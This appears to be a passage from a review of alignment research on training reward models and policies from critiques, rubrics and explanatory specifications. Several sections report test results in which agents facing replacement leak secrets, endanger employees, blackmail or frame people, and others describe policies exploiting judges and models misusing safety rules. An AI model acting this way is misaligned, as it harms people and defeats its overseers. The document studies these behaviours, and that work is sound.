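Developers can build a critic's reasons into the reward instead of training the policy on a critique of one answer. The reward model then applies those reasons to every answer the policy writes, including those nobody has criticized. How well this works depends on how the reward model interprets the reasons.

### A separate reward for each kind of error

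For *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each kind of error that their workers had marked. The relevance model gives each part of a sentence −1 if it finds an error and +1 otherwise, the factual model does the same for whole sentences, and the completeness model scores the whole answer. The reward for token $t$ is

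$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $R_k$ is the reward model for error type $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, and $T_j^k$ is the position where the $j$-th segment ends. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

Suppose a user asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model's first sentence says, incorrectly, that it takes longer, and its second says, correctly, that water boils at a lower temperature there. If relevance has a weight of 0.3 and factual accuracy a weight of 0.5, the first sentence scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and the second scores 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. A standard reward model would give the whole answer a single score, which doesn't identify which sentence is wrong.

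Workers rated the resulting model's answers better than those of a preference-trained model in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. Preference training also reduced factual errors, but the preference-trained model produced more irrelevant and repetitive text than the model it started from. Its reward model picked the right answer in only 57% of test pairs, whereas the completeness model was 71% accurate on its narrower question.

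The method changes both what the reward measures and where in the text it applies. A separate experiment on toxic language changed only where the reward applied. The same automatic toxicity detector scored either the finished text or each sentence as the model added it. Toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with one score per text and to 0.081 with one score per sentence. So part of the benefit of fine-grained rewards can come from placing them better in the text, without more human judgement.

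The weights also let developers choose between qualities. Wu and colleagues trained three versions of the model, changing only the weight on relevance. The table gives the shares of text that the reward models classified as error-free.

| Weight on relevance | Relevant parts of sentences | Factually correct sentences | Completeness score | Length relative to the middle version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
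| 0.4 | 64% | 76% | −0.23 | 76% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 82% | 0.14 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 43% | 86% | 0.24 | 111% |

Ordinary comparisons don't offer this control. In the earlier example of accuracy and confidence, the labels determined only the sum of the two weights, whereas here the developers set each weight themselves. But they can do so only for qualities they chose in advance, and each reward model can still learn the wrong rule for its quality. The relevance model, for instance, often misjudged useful background information. The qualities also conflict. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the source passages, which made its answers about three quarters longer and its completeness score extremely high.

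### When more detail makes the reward worse

Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, tested detailed feedback on image generators. They had about 5,000 generated images, each rated from 1 to 4 by nine people. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. Others first predicted up to twelve attributes, such as whether the image was photorealistic or contained the objects in the prompt, and then combined them in a weighted sum. The direct model predicted ratings of new images better. When the researchers used the reward models to pick images, people preferred the direct model's choice 25.6% of the time and the attribute-based model's 24.9%, and were unsure about the rest.

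One explanation is that people judged the images by qualities that weren't on the list. To test how much the list matters, Collins and colleagues replaced the human ratings with an artificial verdict based only on whether the image was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A reward model trained on these three attributes now did better than one trained on the verdict alone. Adding the other five image attributes helped little, and a model trained only on the wrong attributes did much worse.

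An overall rating is vague, but unlike a list of attributes it can reflect things nobody thought to name. The attribute scores in this study came from AI models, though, so the detailed reward models may have failed because those scores didn't match human judgement. Detailed feedback also takes longer to give. People took 53 seconds on average to judge a pair of images overall, and 186 seconds in total to judge it on eight attributes.

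*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six forms of feedback on ten simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk or merging into traffic. A program used the true reward to generate all the feedback, which consisted of ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. A "description" here is a number assigned to a group of similar situations, so it has little in common with a written critique. Descriptions generally led to the best agents and were the most robust to noise, but a person might find it much harder than a program to put an average value on a group of situations.

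Averaging the reward models from all six forms matched the best single form on one task, but on another it did no better than a typical single form. The study also found that a reward model's agreement with the true reward on stored examples poorly predicted how well agents trained with it would do. In one task, agents came close to expert performance even though the learned reward correlated only weakly with the true one, while in another they did badly despite a high correlation.

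### Reward models that write a critique first

A generative reward model is a language model that writes a critique of an answer and then gives a score or picks the better of two answers. Because it can write critiques, it doesn't need a fixed list of attributes. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) notes that these critiques can also explain the score and suggest improvements.

Language models often write the critiques used to train reward models, and poor critiques can make a reward model less accurate. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024), a reward model built on LLaMA-7B chose the better answer in 55% of reasoning questions when trained without critiques. This rose to 75% with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo but fell to 43% with critiques from a small LLaMA 2 model. A larger reward model with 35 billion parameters improved from 72% to 74% even with the small model's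 critiques.

Human critiques can be too short to learn from. *MM-RLHF* (2025), which trained a reward model for answers about images and video, found that teaching the model to imitate annotators' brief notes brought no significant improvement. The researchers then trained it on expanded versions of the notes.

A generative reward model can also make the right choice for the wrong reason. Developers commonly train these models with reinforcement learning and reward them whenever their choice matches the human label. There are only two options, so a model with a bad argument will often be right by luck. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) gives an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The reward model called both factually correct and picked the first because it was better organized. The human critic also picked the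 first, but did so because the second contained historical errors.

Preference labels alone underdetermine what a reward model learns. When "prefer organized answers" and "prefer accurate answers" lead to the same choice, the label rewards both rules, but the human critique supports only one. Wang and colleagues found that 20–30% of leading models' correct choices came with flawed critiques, as did 44% of those made by one 7-billion-parameter reward model.

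Their remedy is to compare the reward model's critique with the human one. The model gets 1 point for choosing the better answer, plus a bonus if the main arguments of the two critiques overlap enough. It gets nothing for a wrong choice, however good its critique. On the HelpSteer3 dataset, two models trained this way chose the better answer more often than models trained on the labels alone.

The human text seems to supply information that the judging model lacks. Wang and colleagues labelled a small sample of 49 critiques as sound or flawed and asked GPT-5 mini to do the same. It was right 49% of the time on its own and 86% when it compared each critique's main points with those in a human critique.

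Human critiques are scarce, so researchers try to extend a few of them to many comparisons. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, combined 12,000 comparisons that came with human critiques and 48,000 that did not. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max turned the human critiques into lists of points that a good critique should cover. A second model learned to write such lists for new cases and to check the reward model's critiques against them. If a critique covers $m$ points correctly, omits $u$ and gets $e$ wrong, its score is

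$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

Suppose the list for the egg answer has two points, that twelve minutes is too long and that "definitely" is unjustified. A critique that mentions only the time scores $2/(2+1) \approx 0.67$. One that also defends "definitely" scores $2/(2+2) = 0.5$. If the reward model picks the wrong answer in every attempt at a comparison, it is given the list and the points it missed, but not the answer people preferred, and tries again.

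EnGRICH outperformed both training on labels alone and earlier ways of using human critiques on seven tests of how often reward models choose correctly. These results support the view that training on human reasons produces a better judge, but a policy trained on that judge might still exploit its weaknesses.

### Rubrics and who writes them

Developers can also write down the criteria before the policy answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace this approach to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. People wrote a list of general principles, and a language model used them to generate examples for fine-tuning and preference labels. The principles were the same for every prompt. (Developers can also train a model on the text of such a document, which is a different use of it.)

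A rubric is a checklist for one particular prompt. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, each criterion $c_j$ is either met (1) or not (0) and has a weight $w_j$, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a total of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. Suppose the policy recommends all 780 at once. The table shows the marks this answer would get from a strict judge and from a lenient one that accepts half-met criteria.

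| Criterion | Weight | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq at first | 1.0 | No | No |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | No | No |
| Shows the calculation, then lowers the dose for safety | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Says the acidosis is severe and calls for caution | 0.3 | No | Yes |
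| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | No | No |
| **Reward** | | **0.32** | **0.51** |

OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o wrote the training rubrics, using reference answers from experts or stronger models. People's only contribution to a rubric may therefore have been the answer it was based on. Gunjal and colleagues tested how much it matters who writes the rubrics by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on prompts from HealthBench, a medical test for which physicians had written rubrics.

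| Source of the reward | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| A rating from 1 to 10, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| A rating that also considers a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |

The model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians', as long as the model had seen a good answer. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", is easy to reuse, but in this experiment it made a worse reward than rubrics for individual prompts because it missed what mattered in each case.

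GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the final test, so some of the improvement might come from learning to score well with that judge. But the rubric-trained model also did better on a multiple-choice science test, where that wouldn't help. Rubrics can be useful even where a program can check the result. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which combining rubric rewards with program-checked rewards worked better than either alone.

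### What a rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguished two ways training on rubrics goes wrong: the judge may apply the rubric badly, or the rubric may omit something important. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or a much more accurate open model as the judge. They used three leading models to check the results.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward rose throughout training while the checkers' scores levelled off. In the medical run, the share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% by the end. In about a third of such rejections overall, the judge had accepted an answer that met only part of a compound criterion, as the lenient judge did in the bicarbonate example. With the stronger judge, the rejection rate in the medical run stayed between 15%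 and 21%.

But a better judge couldn't make up for what the rubrics omitted. After medical training with the stronger judge, the three checkers preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

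The researchers then sorted 12,956 criteria by what they reward. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Those that reward avoiding something or being verifiably correct carried only 8.6%. It is much harder to list all the ways an answer could be misleading or bloated than to list what a good one should contain. Physicians' rubrics had the same imbalance to a lesser degree, at 76.1% and 22.5%. This is only a correlation, and nobody has yet shown that rebalancing the weights would solve the problem. In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, removing the criteria about mistakes to avoid made no difference to the score. They suggest that models have difficulty predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

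Researchers are working on several remedies. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge so they can see when a policy starts to exploit those biases. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of the criteria at each training step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. Hiding criteria may stop a policy from tailoring its answers to their exact wording, but it doesn't supply criteria that are missing from the rubric.

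### Train, stop, criticize, repeat

People could instead wait to see which mistakes the policy makes and criticize those. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested a training loop that does this:

1. Train the policy against a cheap reward model until it over-optimizes, which means that the reward keeps rising while an expert's opinion of the answers starts to fall.
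2. Stop, and have the expert write critiques of the policy's latest answers.
3. Update the reward model with these critiques and resume training.

They tried it on two tasks that no program can check. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for proposals in AI alignment research. In each case, a copy of the same model served as the reward model. A stronger model acted as the "expert", writing a long critique of each answer and then scoring it from 0 to 100. The expert was Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the plans.

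As an upper limit, Ye and Benton trained each policy directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 graded answers and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They measured every other method by how much of this gain it achieved,

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{S - S_0}{S_{\max} - S_0},$$

where $S_0$ is the expert's average score before training, $S$ is the score after training with the method, and $S_{\max}$ is the upper limit. The table also shows how many times fewer expert judgements each method needed.

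| How the reward model learned from the expert | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| It only received the expert's grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics based on critiques | Up to 35%, 50 times fewer | About 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on fewer critiques and scores | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on more critiques and scores | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

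The grading instructions already contained written principles. For stories, these included being logically coherent and avoiding clichés and explicit philosophical musings. A small model given only these instructions recovered just 8% of the gain, so it evidently couldn't apply them as the expert did.

The expert model wrote each rubric after comparing its own critiques of ten answers with the small model's. Ye and Benton generated 20 rubrics for stories and 10 for research plans, and used the three that agreed best with the expert on other answers. Most of the expert judgements were used to choose between rubrics and watch for over-optimization. The rubrics were clearly better than the instructions alone for stories, but no better for research plans. Rewriting them after the first round brought little further gain in either task.

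Fine-tuning worked much better but needed more data. The smallest version began with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 in each round. Training on very few critiques lowered the reward model's agreement with the expert.

### Critiques without scores, and scores without critiques

Ye and Benton also tested the critiques and scores separately in the story task. A reward model trained only to predict the expert's scores had as much data as the largest fine-tuned version, but the policy still over-optimized within 200 steps of every update. For another reward model, they gave the small model the expert's critique without the score, had it write its own assessment, and then trained it to produce such assessments without seeing the critique. This reward model recovered about 80% of the gain, as much as a version that had seen both critiques and scores.

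So the scores added nothing noticeable once the reward model had the critiques. This is some of the best evidence that written feedback improves how a reward model generalizes, because during training the policy moves away from the answers the expert has judged. A reward model that had learned why a story was good should be more accurate on the new answers than one that had only learned which stories scored well.

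This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the critiques' content, though. The scores-only model gave a score directly, while the others wrote out their reasoning first, and that alone could have made them more robust. A fairer comparison would include a reward model that writes its own critiques but is trained only to match the expert's scores. Ye and Benton didn't test such a model. Wang and colleagues' work on flawed critiques suggests that it would sometimes give the right score for the wrong reasons.

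The timing of the critiques also mattered. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a new policy from scratch with the reward model from each round. The second- and third-round models recovered the full gain, but the first-round model, which had learned only from critiques of the untrained policy, did not. Later critiques probably helped because training had by then produced stories that the reward model scored highly but the expert didn't like. These stories play the same role as the levels with a displaced coin, but nobody had to think of them in advance, because they arose as the policy exploited the reward.

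It would be useful to know before training whether a reward model will hold up. Ye and Benton derive a simple test. Let $A_{\mathrm{pr}}(x,y)$ be the advantage of answer $y$, which is how far its reward lies above the average for the prompt. A small training step changes the probability of the answer by roughly $\eta\,\pi(y\mid x)\,A_{\mathrm{pr}}(x,y)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The expert's average score should then change by

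$$\Delta J_{\mathrm{exp}} \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\mathrm{exp}}(x,y)\,A_{\mathrm{pr}}(x,y)\big],$$

where $R_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is the expert's score. Training should therefore help as long as the reward model and the expert tend to favour the same answers to a prompt. This was useful for choosing between similar reward models, but it was too optimistic. In some runs the expert's score fell even though the correlation was positive, perhaps because stories can suddenly become incoherent or far too long.

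The study covers only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method, and results can vary considerably with the random seed alone. The biggest limitation is that no person gave any feedback. The expert model wrote long, detailed critiques and also judged the final results, so the percentages measure how well the policy learned to satisfy that model. Human critiques may be shorter and less consistent, as the annotators' notes for *MM-RLHF* were. They would also take far longer to collect. If a researcher needed half an hour to criticize an experiment plan, the first 3,000 critiques would take 1,500 hours.

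## Whether explaining the intended rule changes what a model learns

Researchers test whether people can choose how a model generalizes by training it on deliberately confounded data, whose labels fit two rules, and then trying it on cases where the rules disagree.

### Labels that fit two rules

A reward model can score very well on ordinary tests and still fail because of a confound. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robots, using about 52,000 comparisons for each. A program with access to the true reward supplied the labels. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

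| Task | Test comparisons judged correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the robot must bring a spoon to a person's mouth. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the labels fit both "get close to the mouth" and "keep moving in this direction". The reward model learned the second rule, and the robot sometimes moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The learned reward also scored the failing robots above the successful ones, so the failures didn't come from poor optimization. In the reaching task, performance improved greatly when the researchers removed irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds. They could do this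 only because they knew which inputs were irrelevant.

Langosco and colleagues had guessed that models tend to learn a simple proxy when the training data fits both the proxy and the intended rule. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested a similar idea on GPT-2, a small early language model. In one task, each prompt was a film review with a rating at the start. The model earned reward for continuing in a positive tone if the rating was above 6 out of 10, and in a negative tone otherwise. In the confounded training data, the word "review" appeared before every high rating and never before a low one, so the model could earn reward by using the word and ignoring the number.

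The researchers built several such pairs of features and measured how easily GPT-2 could detect each feature before the training. They used minimum description length, which is the number of bits needed to communicate which prompts have the feature, given the model's internal representations. Easier features need fewer bits. When the training data did not separate the two features, the model was more likely to use the intended one if it was relatively easy to detect.

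Counterexamples, such as prompts with the word "review" and a low rating, could correct the model. It needed none when the intended feature was the easiest to detect. In three harder tasks, it handled such prompts correctly only once they made up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data. Even then, it often failed on the opposite case, where the intended feature appeared alone, which it had never seen in training. Cruz and colleagues also left out runs in which the model failed to learn the basic task. Still, their results give a rough estimate of the share of training data that must be counterexamples to resolve an ambiguity, and that share rises steeply when the intended feature is hard for the model to detect.

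### A reason next to each label

Explaining a rule in words might take less effort than supplying counterexamples. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) compared the two directly in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, using examples in a prompt and leaving the model's weights unchanged. In one case, they showed GPT-3 16 reviews: positive film reviews labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labelled 0. When they then asked it to label a positive restaurant review, GPT-3 strongly favoured going by sentiment rather than topic.

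They repeated this with other tasks and other pairs of rules, and tried several ways to steer the model towards the less obvious rule in each pair, such as a rule based on topic, length or punctuation. The table shows how often two versions of GPT-3 followed the less obvious rule when the two rules gave different answers. A score of 50% means the model favours neither rule.

| Addition to the prompt | Original GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 |
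|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Labels that hint at the rule, such as "short" and "long" | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| An instruction that states the rule | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| A reason after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Some examples that separate the rules | 65.5% | 51.6% |

Giving reasons helped the instruction-tuned version more than giving examples that distinguished the rules. An instruction didn't help the original version, so how much words help depends on whether the model has learned to act on them. Strong biases were also hard to change. The instruction-tuned model kept sorting reviews by sentiment even when instructions and examples both indicated that it should sort them by punctuation.

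The reasons came from fixed templates, such as one noting that the review ended with an exclamation mark. They always named the relevant feature, which labellers' explanations often don't. The models are also several generations old, and a reason given in a prompt has no effect once the prompt is removed.

### A remark that spreads too far

Training can make the effect of a remark permanent, but the model must also learn where the remark applies. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." A model trained on this feedback may also drop emojis from messages to friends. The team collected 100 such remarks, half from GPT-4 and half from the researchers, each meant for only some situations.

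Their remedy, C3PO, turns a piece of feedback into example prompts where it does and doesn't apply. GPT-4 first lists kinds of request that the feedback might concern, then writes some prompts that are in scope and others that are near misses. For example, if the feedback asks for code without explanations in answer to specific Python questions, "Write a basic Queue class in Python" is in scope. "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" is a near miss because it mentions Python but calls for an explanation. A third set of prompts, taken from an existing dataset, is unrelated to the feedback.

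For prompts in scope, the model revises its own answer to follow the remark, and training teaches it to prefer the revision to the original. For all the other prompts, it practises its original answers. With $D_{\text{in}}$, $D_{\text{near}}$ and $D_{\text{out}}$ for the three sets, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(D_{\text{in}}) + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(D_{\text{out}}) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(D_{\text{near}}),$$

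where the first term is the loss from Direct Preference Optimization, the other two are ordinary imitation, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set their weights. Stephan and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. In the table, a higher score in the first column means that the model follows the remark better where it applies, and a lower score in the second means that the remark changes less elsewhere. Both scores have a maximum of 1.

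| Method | Follows the remark in scope | Changes out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Remark in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Remark in the prompt, and the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Imitating the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Preferring the revised answers, without other prompts | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

In the fourth row, the examples underdetermine the rule. They are all in scope, so they fit both "do this for Python questions" and "do this always", and the model's behaviour changed more outside the scope than inside it. C3PO worked because its extra examples distinguished between those two rules, much as the displaced coins did in CoinRun.

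So the words took effect through the examples GPT-4 made from them. This saves people from thinking of counterexamples, but a remark's scope then depends on how GPT-4 interprets it. The remark about emails to a boss is easy to interpret, but the one about "definitely" in the egg answer is much harder.

### The same cheeses, different values

Developers can also explain the intended rule before the model sees any examples of it. Suppose a model learns from chat transcripts to say that it prefers cream cheese to Brie. It might be learning to value affordable things, to value American things, or only to prefer one cheese to another. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) used this ambiguity for the most direct test so far of whether an explanation can determine which generalization a model learns.

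The researchers wrote two model specifications, documents that state how a model should behave and why. One justified the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by a liking for American culture. For each specification, they generated a varied collection of synthetic documents discussing it and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on them. They call this stage midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned both copies on the cheese preferences in exactly the same way.

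The two models generalized differently. The first model's answers favored more affordable items in areas the cheese data did not cover, such as art, transport and fashion. The second model's answers were more pro-American on economic and cultural questions. The result held across four training runs.

Models trained on the documents but not the cheese data showed the values less strongly than models trained on both. The cheese data therefore strengthened whichever value the documents had attached to the cheese preferences. This is control over inductive bias in the strict sense, because the fine-tuning data were the same and the developers used the documents to choose which value those data would strengthen.

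### Agents that face replacement

Li and colleagues then tried the method on more serious behaviour. In their tests, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers that it may soon be replaced. It can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential information or putting an employee in danger. The specification for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

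The fine-tuning data consisted of short conversations that followed the specification and included no email tools. The strongest alternative skipped the documents and used conversations that included the model's reasoning, a method based on OpenAI's deliberative alignment.

| Training | Harmful behaviour, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful behaviour, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor conversations | 68% | 54% |
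| Conversations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to this result. Midtraining followed by conversations without reasoning worked better than conversations with reasoning but no midtraining.

Midtraining helped most when conversations were scarce. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. With midtraining, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times less conversational data for the same result. Qwen3 needed about 60 times less compared with training on conversations without reasoning, and 10 times less compared with training on conversations that included it. With enough data, however, conversations with reasoning matched midtraining on Qwen3, and both methods brought harmful behaviour close to zero. Harder tests might still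 show a difference. These comparisons used one training run each, and the reductions in data exclude the 41 million tokens of documents.

The agents' situation was new to the models, but the specification had covered self-preservation, which is what the tests provoke. The experiment therefore shows that an explanation can carry over from advice about a problem to action in an unfamiliar setting. It provides less evidence about problems that the specification's writers never considered.

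### Explained values or more rules

The same method can test whether explaining rules has an effect that adding more rules would not. Li and colleagues wrote three specifications around the same five rules. The first contained only the rules. The second also explained the values behind them, and the third instead added detailed subrules to match the second's length. Both additions made harmful behaviour less common.

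The training conditions differed more clearly in how the models reasoned. Some models trained on the bare rules misused a safety policy to justify doing harm, in 20% of cases for Qwen2.5 and 6% for Qwen3. Explanations lowered these figures to 2% and 0%, while subrules lowered them to 12% and 2%. Apparently, a model is less likely to misuse a rule when it knows what the rule is for. But the comparison covers only five rules and one family of models, and subrules also helped, so it does little to settle the choice between principles and detailed rules.

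### The right action without the reason

In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report similar experiments on Claude models. They started with Claude Sonnet 4, which behaved harmfully in 22% of tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They generated thousands of scenarios very similar to the tests and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate only to 15%.

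They then sampled new responses with an extra instruction, such as to weigh ethical obligations openly and respect established rules. They removed the instruction before training and again kept only transcripts in which the model resisted. These responses tended to discuss the model's values, while the earlier ones often just ignored the temptation. Training on the responses produced with the best instruction lowered the rate to about 3%. Some of these comparisons were repeated with equal numbers of transcripts and gave similar results.

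Both sets showed the right action, so the difference must come from the rest of the text. It may not come from the reasons alone, because the extra instructions also encouraged caution and deference, which could have changed the responses in other ways. Selecting transcripts by their score from Anthropic's preference model worked even worse than selecting them by the action. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging how an agent should behave in these situations.

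In another dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave. The model itself faces no temptation. Training on three million tokens of this advice improved the model as much as training on about 85 million tokens of temptations with reasoned responses. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on the artificial temptations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

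The quality of the reasons mattered. Before training, Claude compared each piece of advice with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. Without that step, the rate of harmful behaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. Scheurer and colleagues similarly used critiques to revise drafts to meet a standard, but here a model, rather than a person, assessed the draft.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who act well and explain themselves. Training on both lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In further experiments, models trained this way kept their advantage through reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour.

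### Stories that faded

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reported a much weaker result. Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) describing fictional AI systems that chose to behave well. They trained a second copy on documents about systems that chose to behave badly, and a third copy skipped this stage. They then trained all three on mathematics, code and reasoning.

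On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order, with the one trained on stories about good behaviour first. On conversational tests, the models trained on good and bad behaviour mostly had similar scores, which were at or above those of the model trained on neither. The model trained on good behaviour did better in a blackmail test, but the one trained on bad behaviour did better on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. Average scores on tests with agents did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggested that either kind of story may make AI misbehaviour more salient, which could help the model learn good behaviour later.

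This is not a failed replication of the cheese experiment, because the training differed in ways that matter.

| | Specification documents | Constitution documents and stories | OpenAI's documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The intended behaviour and the reasons for it | Claude's character, and stories that narrate good decisions | AI systems choosing good or bad actions in fictional scenarios |
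| Models | Llama 3.1 8B and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models | Claude models | A model the size of o4-mini |
| Later training | Examples that follow the specification | General chat, or harmlessness training | Mathematics, code and reasoning, without safety training |

In the cheese experiment, the documents explained examples that the model saw later. OpenAI's stories had no such examples to explain, because the model's later training deliberately left out safety. The result is instead evidence about whether stories alone can give a model good habits that survive months of unrelated training. It doesn't show whether specification documents would keep their effect through the same reasoning training.

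### One contrary example in fifty

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, combined documents with ambiguous examples, and then made the conditions harder. Their models assign crews to fictional trading voyages. A dispatcher could follow the Charter, a set of rules that gives priority to crews with fewer recent voyages and never mentions cost, or could always choose the cheapest crew. The researchers midtrained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about one kind of dispatcher or the other. They then fine-tuned the copies on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the one with priority under the Charter.

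When the rules later disagreed, the Charter model followed the Charter 90% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This confirms the cheese result on a larger model with unfamiliar rules. But when 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) went against the documents, the Charter model followed the Charter 13% of the time. In the reverse case, the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

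That collapse is what a good learner should do with the data, even if it may also look like a failure of explanation. Once some examples contradict the Charter, profit fits all 8,192 examples and the Charter fits only 98%. The labels now distinguish between the two rules, so the documents no longer settle which one the model learns. In CoinRun, displacing the coin in a similar 2% of levels had also redirected the agents.

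People make mistakes, so a developer may want the stated rule to outweigh a few bad examples. Random mistakes might do less damage than examples that all favour one rival rule. But when Baines and colleagues used a mixture in which 10% of the examples favoured the Charter and 10% favoured profit, so that neither rule fitted everything, both kinds of midtraining still lost some of their influence. Labellers who consistently reward the longer or more flattering answer would supply a rival rule in far more than 2% of examples.

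The contaminated Charter model could still describe the Charter and still described itself as putting rules before profit, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change. A similar mismatch between what models wrote and what they chose appeared in an experiment with Gemma-4-26B that replaced imitation with reinforcement learning on the ambiguous task. Models that reasoned in writing first sometimes quoted the Charter and then picked the cheapest crew. Without written reasoning, midtraining raised Charter-following by only 8 percentage points after reinforcement learning, compared with 34 points after imitation.

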